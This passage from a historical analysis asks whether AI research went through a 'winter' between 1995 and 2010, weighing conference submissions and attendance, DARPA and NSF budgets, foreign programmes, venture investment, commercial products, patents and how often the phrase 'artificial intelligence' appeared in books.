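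Paper counts from different years need to be compared with care, because AAAI competed for papers with the biennial International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in odd-numbered years when both met. AAAI met in most years, but ConfIDent, a database of academic conferences, lists no AAAI meeting in 1985, 1989, 1995, 2001, 2003 or 2009. IJCAI received 1,112 papers in 1995. In 1999 it received 750 and AAAI received 400, for a total of 1,150. IJCAI's own count therefore fell by about a third between those years, but the total for the two conferences rose slightly.

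A fairer comparison uses only years in which one of the two conferences met:

- When only AAAI met, submissions fell from 817 in 1986 to 475 in 1998 and 431 in 2000. They were still at 453 in 2004, then rose to 774 in 2006 and 937 in 2008.
- When only IJCAI met, submissions fell from 1,112 in 1995 to 796 in 2001, then rose to 913 in 2003 and 1,290 in 2009.

Submissions to AAAI nearly halved between 1986 and 2000, and submissions to IJCAI fell by 28% between 1995 and 2001. They reached their low point around 2000, at about the same time as attendance did in Haigh's data. This is good evidence that the general AI conferences were in a slump in the second half of the 1990s that affected researchers as well as exhibitors.

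The same figures are evidence against a winter lasting until 2010. Submissions to AAAI had passed their 1986 level by 2007, when the conference received 921 papers even though IJCAI also met that year. Submissions to IJCAI had passed their 1995 level by 2005. Each researcher was also writing more papers by then, so the number of people submitting may have recovered a few years later than the number of papers.

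### The move to specialist conferences

In the 1980s AAAI and IJCAI dominated the field. By the early 2010s, according to Haigh, AI researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. Four of the largest were

- the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now called NeurIPS), which began in 1987 as a meeting on neural networks
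- the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML)
- the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR)
- the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA)

The table shows how many papers these four and the two general conferences received.

| Conference | About 2000 | 2005 | 2008 or 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 431 (2000) | 803 | 937 (2008) |
| IJCAI | 796 (2001) | 1,329 | 1,290 (2009) |
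| NIPS | 650 (2001) | 822 | 1,105 (2009) |
| ICML | 249 (2001) | 491 | 583 (2008) |
| CVPR | 920 (2001) | 1,160 | 1,464 (2009) |
| ICRA | 1,051 (2001) | 1,700 | 1,478 (2008) |
| **Two general conferences** | **1,227** | **2,132** | **2,227** |
| **All six** | **4,097** | **6,305** | **6,857** |

By about 2000 the four specialist conferences were receiving 70% of the papers submitted to all six, so a history based only on AAAI and IJCAI would miss most of the field. Over the next eight years total submissions grew by two thirds, or 6% to 7% a year. That growth is hard to describe as a winter, although it was slower than the growth in published papers over the decade.

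The move away from the general conferences seems to have continued until about 2004. AAAI's submissions hardly changed between 2000 and 2004, while ICRA's grew by a third. The University of Southern California's engineering school (USC Viterbi, 2006) reported that attendance at AAAI had fallen in recent years because AI had produced so many specialist meetings. Attendance then rose by more than 50% in 2006.

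The school credited much of the rise to the conference's two chairs, one of whom worked at its own research institute. The timing probably helped too, because the 2006 meeting marked fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, and the 2005 meeting had competed with IJCAI. But submissions to AAAI had already risen by 77% the year before, so good organisation and timing do not fully explain the revival.

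Attendance figures show a similar contrast between the general conferences and the whole group. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, an analysis of AI Index data, found that the same six conferences drew 27,396 people in 2018, 3.76 times their 2011 total, which was therefore about 7,300. The NIPS organisers counted 1,452 people at their conference in 2011 (NeurIPS, 2025), which leaves about 5,800 for the other five.

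AAAI and IJCAI together could have matched the 5,100 people at AAAI-86 only if the remaining three conferences had shared about 700 visitors. That is not plausible, because each of the three was receiving hundreds of papers a year, and CVPR well over a thousand. So the general conferences were still well below their 1986 attendance in 2011, while the six conferences together drew about 40% more people than AAAI had in 1986. The 40% figure somewhat overstates the growth, because the 1986 count leaves out people who attended the vision and robotics meetings that year. Haigh's date for the full recovery, the early 2010s, looks about right.

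That recovery came mainly from researchers, who replaced the business visitors of the 1980s. NIPS drew a few hundred people in its early years, according to Axios' *Behind the boom in machine learning* (2017). In 2010 it drew 1,354, more than the research scientists and academics who can be identified at AAAI-88. If the 1986 baseline counted only researchers, combined attendance would have recovered well before the early 2010s, possibly by the mid-2000s.

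### Other problems with attendance figures

Conference schedules distort yearly totals of both attendance and papers. Of the two general conferences, only AAAI met in 1986 and 2010, only IJCAI met in 1995, and both met in 1999 and 2005. The IEEE Computer Society lists no CVPR meeting in 2002. Averaging over two or more years reduces the distortion.

Attendance also depends on where a conference is held. A conference on software agents that started in 2002 with about 700 people drew 471 in 2003, 777 in 2005 and 515 in 2007. Interest in software agents is unlikely to have swung that much in so few years. A single low year, such as 1999, is therefore weak evidence of a decline unless the years around it are low as well. AAAI's submissions were also low in 1998 and 2000, which makes the slump around 1999 more believable.

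The attendance figures probably understate the decline because of how the conferences were chosen. Shoham and colleagues collected figures back to 1984 for conferences that led the field in 2018 and could supply yearly data. A meeting that shut down in the 1990s would not appear, and meetings on expert systems were more likely than most to shut down. Some organisers could supply only estimates, which Shoham and colleagues treated as accurate. They also warn that organisers book venues more than a year ahead, so attendance can understate demand. This matters more for the crowded conferences of the late 2010s than for 1999.

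Adding up attendance at every conference also exaggerates the recovery. A machine-learning researcher who went to both NIPS and ICML in 2010 counts twice, whereas in 1986 the same person might have gone only to AAAI. As the field split up, combined attendance therefore grew faster than the number of researchers.

Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) starts in 2010, too late to show the slump. Later growth also makes changes in its first few years hard to see. Attendance at NIPS, for example, rose by 24% between 2010 and 2012, but that rise is tiny next to the roughly 26,000 people who registered in 2025.

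### Society membership

Membership of AI societies also fell after the boom, though apparently by much less than conference attendance. The AAAI minutes from March 1993 record a decline over the previous two years without giving totals, but the society's accounts allow a rough estimate. In 1987 regular members paid $25 a year and the society made a surplus of $319,208 on memberships, so its income from dues was at least that much, equivalent to about 12,800 regular members. In 1992 the fee was $40 and income from dues was $446,031, equivalent to about 11,200.

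The fall was therefore at least 13% by this measure. The estimate is crude because students paid less and libraries paid more, and the 1987 income was probably higher than the surplus. Even so, AAAI seems to have kept many of its members when its exhibition business had almost disappeared. This is only modest evidence of continued interest, because paying $40 for a magazine and a discount was a much smaller commitment than renting a stand.

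National AI societies in Europe belonged to an umbrella organisation called ECCAI, which said in the minutes of its 1999 general assembly that it represented more individual members than any other AI umbrella society in the world (ECCAI, 1999). That year it also introduced a fellowship programme and gave its first prize for a doctoral dissertation. The membership claim is ECCAI's own and doesn't show whether numbers were rising, but it suggests that European AI societies were still active in the year when conference attendance was lowest.

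### Professors, courses and doctorates

Universities changed much less than the conferences did. Haigh writes that he has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other areas of computer science. This is a historian's judgment rather than a count, but it is consistent with the success of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which appeared in 1995 and quickly became the standard undergraduate text around the world.

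University teaching did change. Haigh studied computing at Manchester, where in 1994 the AI group had seven members, two of whom worked on neural networks. Students who started a year after him were taught neural networks in the regular second-year AI courses. The enrolment figures that Shoham and colleagues collected from universities begin only in 2010, so they can't show how student interest changed before then. Nearly every university also told them that enrolment depended on how many places it could offer, so even a longer series might not have measured demand.

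The survival of courses and professors is weaker evidence against a winter than it may seem. A tenured professor can keep a job for thirty years whether or not anyone is interested in the subject, and departments rarely remove a course while someone is there to teach it. Haigh found that the shortage of grants hurt younger people, by reducing opportunities for graduate students and for postdocs, who are recent doctoral graduates on short research contracts.

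The National Research Council reports that graduate enrolment at the main American AI centres grew rapidly in the first decade of DARPA funding, which began in the 1960s. Professors use grants to pay doctoral students, so a department that loses grants can lose much of its research capacity while keeping all its professors. Someone finishing a doctorate in 1996 could therefore have experienced a winter even if the department's staff had not changed since 1986.

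By the end of the period, AI was a common choice for doctoral students. The AI Index (2021), using the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee survey of North American departments, reported that AI accounted for 14.2% of new computer science doctorates in the United States in 2010. Many of those students would have started around 2004 or 2005, just as submissions to AAAI and IJCAI were recovering. A single year's share cannot show whether AI had been gaining or losing students before then.

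## Public research money: what governments spent and how far it can be traced

From the 1960s through the 1990s, DARPA provided most of the US government's money for AI research, according to the National Research Council. A winter in American public funding should therefore show up there first. The available budget figures suggest a deep cut at DARPA by the mid-1990s and a partial recovery around 2005. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university computer science, slowly increased its spending through most of the period. The record has large gaps, especially for DARPA between 1997 and 2004 and for almost every country outside the United States.

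### The last full count, 1984 to 1988

The last complete series for US federal spending on AI ends in 1988. Goldstein compiled it in 1992, and the National Research Council reprinted it. It separates basic research, which aims at understanding, from applied research, which aims at a particular use. Years are fiscal years, which start the previous October.

| Federal AI spending, $ million | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
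|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86 |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 170.5 | 188 |
| **Total** | **105.6** | **252** | **274** |
| DARPA's part of the total | 77.6 | 179 | 187 |

Total spending grew 2.6-fold in four years, while consumer prices rose by 14%. Nearly all of this growth came before 1987. From 1986 to 1988 spending rose by 9% and prices by 8%, so public funding had already almost stopped growing in real terms when the market for Lisp machines collapsed. DARPA's budget for basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million in the last year of the series, but civilian agencies raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, which offset the cut.

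Strategic Computing accounted for $115 million of the 1988 total. DARPA had planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years and committed about 60% of the money to industry. More than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. Much of the money never went to universities, so the 1988 peak is a high baseline for judging university research.

### Why no later series matches it

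DARPA never formally closed Strategic Computing, so there is no cancelled budget line to mark its end. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a history of the programme according to which the agency's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet".

DARPA then spread its AI money over several programmes, each with its own military application. One of them, Intelligent Integration of Information, combined data from different sources to give commanders a better picture of the battlefield. Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* says that the term "AI" fell out of favour after the late 1980s and that terms such as "distributed agents" and "probabilistic reasoning" replaced it. The titles DARPA used in the 1990s fit this account well, though it is a recollection rather than a count of budget titles.

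A search of budget documents for "artificial intelligence" could miss public money for AI research, such as the federal funding of the speech-recognition company Dragon Systems. DARPA gave the company the first of several contracts for speech recognition in 1986 and another for machine-assisted translation in 1991. In 1993 the company won an award from the Technology Reinvestment Project, a federal scheme whose name doesn't mention AI.

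No single office was responsible for adding up the spending. According to the National Research Council's chapter on how the US government organised its support, computing research had no overarching framework, and the agencies that funded it had grown out of different wars and crises.

Even historians whom DARPA hired had trouble getting its records. The agency commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the programme's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), and promised them unrestricted access to its files, but by their account never fully provided it. DARPA later withdrew its funding for the book. Roland writes that they got more and better documents from former employees' garages, attics and basements than from the agency. He saw little sign of a cover-up; officials just could not understand why anyone wanted the files.

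The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, found that federal AI spending was still hard to track because agencies lack standard and timely reporting (SCSP, 2024). The official yearly figures it cites begin in 2019, 31 years after Goldstein's figures end.

### DARPA in the mid-1990s

The National Research Council describes two DARPA budget lines from this period that included AI. The Intelligent Systems and Software programme, which funded applied research, received about $60 million in 1995. The information sciences budget, which funded basic research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a 45% cut after inflation.

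Both budget lines included work other than AI. Intelligent Systems and Software also covered tools for programmers and manufacturing automation, and information sciences included microelectronics. The 45% cut may have fallen partly on work unrelated to AI, or AI may have been cut by more than 45%.

The two budget lines still allow a rough comparison with 1988. If the information sciences budget was no higher in 1995 than in 1991, the two lines totalled at most $95 million in 1995. DARPA's $187 million in 1988 was worth about $241 million at 1995 prices, so the two lines came to less than 40% of the 1988 level. Other programmes also funded AI by an unknown amount, but even if they had doubled the total, DARPA would still have spent about a fifth less than in 1988.

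This is good evidence of a funding winter at the field's largest sponsor in the mid-1990s, but much weaker evidence for the years that followed. Yearly DARPA figures for 1997 to 2004, half of the period in question, would have to be pieced together programme by programme.

### Cognitive computing, 2003 to 2010

In the early 2000s DARPA openly returned to the goal of building intelligent machines, under the name "cognitive systems". Ronald Brachman, who ran its information processing office, told a conference in March 2004 that "Today's computer systems are creatures of ignorance" (Nextgov, *DARPA aims for machine cognition*, 2004). He wanted computers that could reason and learn from experience.

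The best-known result was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), a programme to build software assistants for military commanders. The assistants were supposed to learn their users' habits, sort email, prepare briefings and take advice in ordinary language. The largest PAL project was CALO, led by the research institute SRI International in California. DARPA described PAL as its first broad research programme in cognitive systems since Strategic Computing, which implies that it had gone without one for about a decade.

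Cognitive computing got its own line in DARPA's budget in 2005. The planned figures below come from the *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005), which set out DARPA's research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) spending plans for Congress. The later figures come from the sheets for 2006, 2007 and 2008 and from DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010).

| Cognitive computing, $ million | Planned in February 2005 | Latest figure |
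|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 149.8 | 145.8 |
| 2006 | 200.8 | 159.2 |
| 2007 | 241.0 | 165.4 |
| 2008 | 263.4 | 174.7 (estimate) |
| 2009 | 274.2 | 122.8 |
| 2010 | 301.2 | 144.2 (estimate) |

The zero for 2004 is misleading. PAL was already running by then, so DARPA must have been paying for it from other budget lines. The jump to $146 million in 2005 was partly or mostly a change in bookkeeping. Treating it as the end of a winter would date the recovery too late and make it look too sudden.

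Budget plans would also overstate the growth in spending. In February 2005 DARPA expected its cognitive computing budget to double by 2010, but spending rose by about a fifth until 2008 and then fell. By 2010 it was slightly below its 2005 level in cash terms and about 11% below after inflation.

Congress made some of the cuts. It took $35 million out of the 2006 budget for one of the three cognitive computing projects, and DARPA then scaled back its request for the following year. Another part of the decline came from a transfer. For 2009, DARPA moved the more mature PAL technology to a separate budget category so that it could go into military command systems. Some of it later became part of the Army's Command Post of the Future, a system that shows commanders different kinds of data on one display, according to DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)*. But PAL's budget was only $39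 million in 2007 and $34 million in 2008, so the transfer cannot account for the whole gap between plan and outcome.

Some of the money also went to work that few people would call AI. In 2005, $9.9 million went to computer systems that could repair themselves after an attack, and another $9.9 million went to new kinds of processors. Without those two amounts, the line comes to about $126 million.

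### How the definition changes the answer

DARPA's spending in 1988 and 2005 can serve as a worked example of both inflation and definitions. The US consumer price index averaged 118.3 in 1988 and 195.3 in 2005, so the 1988 figure in 2005 prices is

$187 million × 195.3 ÷ 118.3 = $309 million

If only cognitive computing counts as AI, DARPA spent $146 million on AI in 2005. That was 53% less than in 1988 after adjusting for inflation, or 22% less without the adjustment.

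Strategic Computing, however, also included speech recognition, computer vision and a self-driving vehicle. A fair comparison has to include the same subjects in 2005, when DARPA funded many of them under other headings. Language translation, which included recognising foreign speech, had its own line of $57.4 million that year. The old Intelligent Systems and Software heading still had $16.6 million, before dropping to zero in 2006. Vision and robotics were spread across other programmes, so the $50 million for them in the last row of the table is an assumption.

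| What counts as AI in 2005 | DARPA spending, $ million | Change since 1988, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive computing | 146 | −53% |
| The above, plus speech and translation | 203 | −34% |
| The above, plus intelligent systems and software | 220 | −29% |
| The above, plus $50 million for vision and robotics | 270 | −13% |

Spending on vision and robotics would have had to be about $89 million to close the gap. That is a large sum, but DARPA was funding several robotics programmes in these years, as well as prizes for driverless vehicle races. The 1988 figure may also be too high, because Strategic Computing supported parallel computers and microchips, and Goldstein's total may include some of that spending.

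DARPA's AI funding in 2005 was about half its 1988 level on a narrow count, but not far below it if the count includes the kinds of work the agency classed as machine intelligence in the 1980s. I find the broader count more convincing, because the narrower one compares a whole programme with one part of its successor. The drop from the peak on the broader count is hard to call a winter.

### The 2005 dispute over university funding

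Just as cognitive computing was getting its own budget, American computer scientists were complaining that DARPA had abandoned them. *The New York Times* reported their complaints in April 2005, relying largely on figures DARPA had given the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university departments and research laboratories, published the main numbers in *Must Read* (2005).

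DARPA's total spending on computer science rose from $546 million in 2001 to $583 million in 2004, but the universities' share fell from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39% to 21% of the total. Most of the drop came after 2002, when universities still received $207 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge*. These figures leave out classified work and grants on which a university was a subcontractor, so universities may have lost somewhat less than it appears.

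CRA had an interest in larger budgets, but the numbers came from DARPA, which had no reason to exaggerate the fall. That makes this one of the best-documented cuts of the whole period. Whether it was a cut in AI is much less clear. CRA lists the five reasons that DARPA gave the Senate:

- its supercomputing programme had moved from research to building machines
- it was paying for much less unclassified research on information security
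- Congress had ended the programmes connected with Total Information Awareness, a controversial surveillance project, which cost universities $11 million to $12 million a year
- research on intelligent software had matured and moved on to integration into larger systems
- more of the money was classified, and universities received none of that part

Only the fourth reason is clearly about AI, and it is consistent with the disappearance of the Intelligent Systems and Software line after 2005. DARPA did not say how much of the $91 million each reason accounted for, apart from the small amount for the surveillance programmes. A university AI researcher may have lost a grant for intelligent software in 2003 and gained one for cognitive systems in 2004.

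Complaints from the time need the same care. David Patterson, a computer systems researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, turned to companies for money to set up a new laboratory. He told IEEE Spectrum that funders had become conservative and that calling a proposal ambitious now tended to count against it. His complaint is useful evidence of the mood in university computing but poor evidence for an AI winter, because it was about federal support for computing in general.

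According to the Senate answers, DARPA's support for computer science also averaged $578 million a year, adjusted for inflation, over a longer period of 13 years, roughly 1992 to 2004. The average could hide large swings, but the totals for 2001 and 2004 were both close to it. If DARPA was spending less on AI in the 1990s, it was probably because it preferred other kinds of computing, not because it had lost interest in computing overall. DARPA had no university figures from before 2001, citing "data constraints", so its answers don't show whether universities had already lost money in the 1990s.

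### The National Science Foundation

NSF funds university research through competitive grants. The agency's budgets for this period are better documented than DARPA's because one division, Information and Intelligent Systems, funded most of NSF's AI research.

The division's budget was $34.6 million in 1997 (CRA's *FY 1999 CISE Budget*), $41.4 million in 2000 (NSF's *Summary of FY2002 Budget Request to Congress*), $49.1 million in 2001 (NSF's *Summary of FY 2003 Budget Request to Congress*) and $51.7 million in 2002. It rose 49% in those five years, or 33% after inflation, while attendance at the general AI conferences was near its lowest point.

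The division also funded work outside AI. NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, the directorate's budget request for 2004, splits the division's work into two parts. About $23 million was for "human-computer systems", including robotics and interface design. Another $29 million was for "information systems", which ranged from AI and machine learning to databases, digital libraries and the social effects of computers. Under a strict definition, perhaps half of the total would count as AI.

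A broader definition of AI would include money from other sources. From 2000, NSF also ran Information Technology Research, a large program whose budget grew from $90 million to $218 million in four years. It funded some work on speech and language, along with many other subjects. The 2004 request also names Fred Jelinek among the researchers supported by the intelligent-systems division, which was responsible for AI. Jelinek had moved from IBM to Johns Hopkins University, and the division was now funding his work on speech recognition.

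NSF then reorganised its divisions and warned that no figures connect the new ones with the old ones before 2003. The new division of the same name had $80.0 million in 2004, according to NSF, but the apparent jump from $51.7 million in 2002 is not real growth. The new division had $119.3 million in 2007 (NSF's request for 2009), $139.3 million in 2008 (NSF's request for 2010) and $150.9 million in 2009 (NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*).

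At first sight the division's budget nearly doubled between 2004 and 2009. But NSF was winding down Information Technology Research at the same time, from $218 million to $78 million, and moving work back into the ordinary divisions. The budgets themselves allow a rough correction. Suppose that each of the three research divisions had received the same share of the special scheme as it did of ordinary money:

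- in 2004, intelligent systems had 29% of the divisional money, and 29% of everything, including the special scheme, was $143 million
- in 2009, it had 30% of the divisional money, and 30% of everything was $175 million

On that assumption, the division's funding rose by 22% over five years, not 89%. Prices rose by about 14% over the same period, so growth after inflation was 7%. In 2009 the division also received a one-off $61.2 million from the government's economic stimulus.

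Funding was growing, but competition for it was growing faster. CRA's *Concerns about the Status of the Federal Effort in IT R&D* (2005) reports that NSF's computing directorate approved 16% of competitive proposals in 2004, down from 24% in 2002. NSF had predicted 25% for 2004. The 16% rate was the directorate's lowest in a decade and the lowest of any NSF directorate. CRA blamed DARPA's withdrawal from universities and growth in the number of researchers.

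NSF's rising share of federal funding supports that explanation. NSF provided 52% of federal money for basic academic research in computing in 2000 and 86% in 2004, although the two figures may be based on slightly different definitions of computing. As other agencies pulled back, more people applied to NSF. A young researcher who failed to get a grant in 2004 could easily have concluded that funding was collapsing, even though NSF's budget had never been larger. By 2009 the approval rate had recovered to 31%, helped by the stimulus.

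### Basic and applied research

Some researchers who recall a winter may be remembering lost freedom as much as lost money. In Goldstein's figures, applied work rose from 58% of federal AI spending in 1984 to 69% in 1988. Even without Strategic Computing, which DARPA classed as applied from the start, the applied share rose from 22% to 46%. The National Research Council reports that researchers also noticed a change at DARPA, which had once supported a few centres and let them choose their own problems but now wanted results for particular military uses.

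The fall in the information sciences budget continued this trend into the 1990s. It is the clearest sign that basic research lost more funding than applied research, since DARPA still had about $60 million for Intelligent Systems and Software in 1995.

The official labels are less helpful for the 2000s. DARPA classed all its cognitive computing as applied research, explaining in its budget sheets that the work would bring about "the next revolution in computing". But it also described one of the projects there as seeking "fundamental scientific improvements" in the understanding of intelligent systems. A university scientist would have called much of that basic research. The National Research Council considers such categories somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence, so a shift of a few percentage points between basic and applied work is weak evidence, though a 45% cut in one basic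 research budget is harder to dismiss.

### Was the funding winter Anglo-American?

Most of the evidence for a funding winter comes from one American agency. Other governments started or continued programmes relevant to AI during these years, but they mostly reported the money under broader headings. We can therefore check whether they abandoned the field, but not how much they spent on it.

Japan's government gave up on the Fifth Generation project's approach to AI but kept funding others. In Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario, the project would fail and the government would then abandon computing. Instead, in 1992 the ministry behind the project began a ten-year successor, the Real World Computing programme, which supported pattern recognition, neural networks and parallel computers.

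The European Union funded research through multi-year framework programmes. ESPRIT, the information-technology programme from the 1980s boom, ran until the late 1990s. Its successor, Information Society Technologies, had about €3.6 billion for 1998 to 2002, but this covered everything from microchips to electronic commerce, and AI was a small part with no separate total. From 2003 the European Commission invited proposals specifically for "cognitive systems", which makes EU money for AI easier to identify in the second half of the period than in the first.

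South Korea is the best-studied exception. *Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea* (Shin, 2018) counted books and articles published there with the keywords "brain", "neuro" and "artificial intelligence", and found steady growth through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Government money supported much of the research. Shin's later article, *The Spring of Artificial Intelligence in Its Global Winter*, dates this AI spring to 1987–1993 and says it arose because computers could not yet process Korean well and foreign researchers were unlikely to solve that problem.

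This is strong evidence that the winter of the late 1980s was not worldwide, but it has little bearing on 1995 to 2010 because Shin's period ends in 1993. *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea*, an overview in *AI Magazine*, also warns that AI in Korea had not always flourished and compares its history with the ups and downs elsewhere. The evidence therefore does not establish that Korean funding grew steadily throughout the American winter. Haigh's remark about rising publications and funding in South Korea probably rests on Shin's research too, in which case it is not independent support.

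Funding totals can be a poor guide to what mattered. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which receives both public and private money, started a programme on neural computation under Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. The programme brought together a small group of researchers who still believed in neural networks, and paid for meetings and collaboration more than for large laboratories. Its budget was tiny by DARPA's standards and would barely change a national total. The programme is therefore weak evidence about the general level of funding, although its members' work later made it famous.

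China's government planned to increase support for AI during this period. Its national science and technology plan, published in 2006, aimed to raise the country's total spending on research and development to 2.5% of economic output by 2020. The plan listed intelligent perception and intelligent service robots among the technologies to support, so part of the new money was meant for AI, although not under that name. This added support to a field in which China's output of papers was already rising quickly.

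## Companies, products and the avoided name

Between 1995 and 2010, companies built AI methods into a growing range of products. Over the same years, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became rarer in books, and some entrepreneurs believed that using it scared off investors. The growth in products is some evidence of a recovery, but the declining use of the name suggests that the winter lasted until at least 2010.

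### Venture capital

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that nobody wanted to fund AI start-ups after the 1980s bubble burst. By 2000 some of the money had returned. Yearly venture investment in American AI start-ups grew sixfold after 2000, to about $3.3 billion, according to *Stanford AI Index finds rapid technical progress industry growth*, Computerworld's article on the index's 2017 edition. The figure for 2000 must therefore have been about $550 million.

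Investors put about $105 billion into American start-ups of all kinds in 2000, according to InfoCaptor's *Venture Capital Investment Analytics on 20 years of investment data*, so AI companies received roughly 0.5% of the total. Shoham and colleagues, whose chart of AI venture funding starts in 1995, attribute the general boom of 1997 to 2000 to the dot-com bubble, in which investors overpaid for almost anything connected with the internet. After the crash, total venture investment stayed below half its 2000 level until at least 2014. If AI companies had kept their 0.5% share, they would have received less than $275 million a year, and a chart of AI funding alone would seem to show investors losing interest in AI.

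AI start-ups in 2000 were few but well funded. Their number grew 14-fold after that year while investment grew sixfold, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, so the average start-up received about 2.3 times as much in 2000 as in the mid-2010s. A single deal could therefore noticeably change total investment. In 2000, AT&T bought a $60 million stake in Tellme, a telephone voice-recognition company, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to buy voice recognition startup TellMe* (2007). If the index includes that stake, it made up about a ninth of the year's AI investment.

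The list of AI companies behind these charts is also much newer than the investments. For the 2018 edition, Shoham and colleagues searched 14 categories, including "machine learning" and "facial recognition", in Crunchbase, an online business directory that opened in 2007. They found 4,477 companies, 1,096 of which also appeared in a database of venture-backed firms. That database is proprietary, so they could publish the chart but not the yearly figures.

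This method can miss a company that closed in 2003, because it may never have had a Crunchbase page. None of the 14 categories covers expert systems, business rules or robotics, which also lowers the early figures. The method can also overcount, because a company that raised money in 2001 for something else may have called itself an AI company by 2017. Shoham and colleagues checked a random sample of 109 companies and judged that 62% developed AI systems, while the rest probably only used them. The missing companies probably matter most for the 1990s and early 2000s, so the chart is better evidence that AI start-ups could raise money in 2000 than that they raised little in the years around it.

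### Products in use

Sales of products marketed as AI were small. The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million, or 70% of all commercial AI. That implies a total market of about $360 million, little more than a third of the $1 billion a year that companies were investing in AI in 1985. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because the older figure includes what companies spent on their own AI departments. More than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were still in use.

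Companies marketed other AI technology by describing what it did. Dragon Systems, founded by James and Janet Baker, had offered dictation software since 1990, but users had to pause between words. Late in 1993 the Bakers realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for continuous speech, and sold a quarter of the company to the disk-drive maker Seagate to pay for expansion. Dragon NaturallySpeaking came out in July 1997 with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and IBM released a competing product in August. By the end of the year the two companies had sold more than 75,000 copies.

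Analysts expected a $4 billion speech-recognition market by 2001. Even at $200 a copy, the 1997 sales would have come to only $15 million, so some expectations for speech recognition were also inflated. Steve Young, a speech researcher at Cambridge, wrote in his introduction to *Talking to Machines* that the technology reached the mainstream only with Apple's Siri and Google Now, which appeared after 2010. But Nuance, the later owner of Dragon's software, was still selling it for PCs in December 2009, when it released a free iPhone version, according to *Nuance Dragon dictation and search available for Apple iPhone from App Store*.

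Cheque reading was a less visible success. Researchers at Bell Labs had trained neural networks on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service since the mid-1980s. After field trials, the equipment maker NCR built their technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Yann LeCun and his colleagues, who designed the system, wrote in 1998 that it was reading several million cheques a day. The machines were routine equipment for banks, and customers would have had no reason to know that they contained a neural network.

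Microsoft's Lumiere project, which began in 1993, used Bayesian networks, a method that links uncertain beliefs and updates them as evidence arrives. The program watched what a user did and estimated how likely the person was to need help with each of many topics, and how likely they were to mind an interruption. Lumiere became the basis of the assistant in Office 97, best known as an animated paper clip. The assistant brought AI research to a huge number of users, but many of them found it irritating.

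Web search is harder to classify. HPCwire (2000) reported that AI had spun off search engines that recognised patterns in data, and newer ones that learned which results their users tended to look at. Search engines also depend on databases, networks and methods for ranking links that owe little to AI, so it would be wrong to credit the whole industry to AI.

iRobot, which Rodney Brooks founded with his students, sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners for homes in the 2000s. Products like these show that AI research had commercial value in the period. Its total value is harder to estimate, because nobody separated out the share of Office's revenue that came from the assistant, or the share of a cheque machine's price that came from the neural network.

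### Patents

Patents give a rough idea of how widely companies were using, or hoping to use, AI. The National Research Council searched for patents on AI, expert systems, neural networks, "intelligent systems", "adaptive agents" and "adaptive systems". The number granted each year in the United States grew by about 22% a year, from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. The annual number of American patents of all kinds rose by only about half over the same period.

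The broader terms account for most of the 1996 total. A search limited to AI, expert systems and neural networks found fewer than 20 patents in 1988 and more than 120 in 1996. The growth rate was similar, at about 25% a year, so the choice of terms affects the number of patents found much more than their growth rate.

A bigger problem is that the US patent office changed its rules on whether inventors could patent algorithms. The National Research Council says this undoubtedly contributed to the increase. A company that kept a method secret in 1985 might have patented the same method in 1995, so the count can't show how much of the growth came from new inventions.

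Most owners of these patents were large manufacturers. From 1976 to 1997 IBM held the most, with 297, followed by Hitachi with 192 and Motorola with 114. Toyota had 60 and Ford 53. This pattern fits the National Research Council's view that companies were building AI into larger systems, from computers to cars, though many patents never lead to a product.

A separate series by Shoham and colleagues counts patents worldwide from 2004 to 2014. Patents from inventors in South Korea and in Taiwan grew almost fivefold over the decade, or about 17% a year, faster than in the other leading countries. The series uses patent-office categories for "cognition and meaning understanding" and "human-interface technology", and the second probably includes many inventions that have little to do with AI. Its totals can't be joined to the earlier American ones. Patents grew quickly up to the mid-1990s and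 again after 2004, which is evidence against a long commercial winter, but neither series covers 1997 to 2003, the years around the dot-com crash.

### Books, newspapers and politicians

The clearest evidence for a long winter comes from books. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh used Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of English texts. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" rose steadily in the 1970s, rose sharply in the 1980s and fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010 they were less than a third as frequent as at their peak, and still falling. Mentions of "expert systems", which had been just as common in the late 1980s, fell even faster.

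Haigh's chart shows frequencies relative to everything else in print, so the line can fall even if the number of books about AI stays the same. Like the phrase searches of paper databases, it also misses work under other names. The chart is strong evidence that people wrote less about "artificial intelligence" by name, and that the decline was still under way in 2010, but it provides little evidence about the amount of research.

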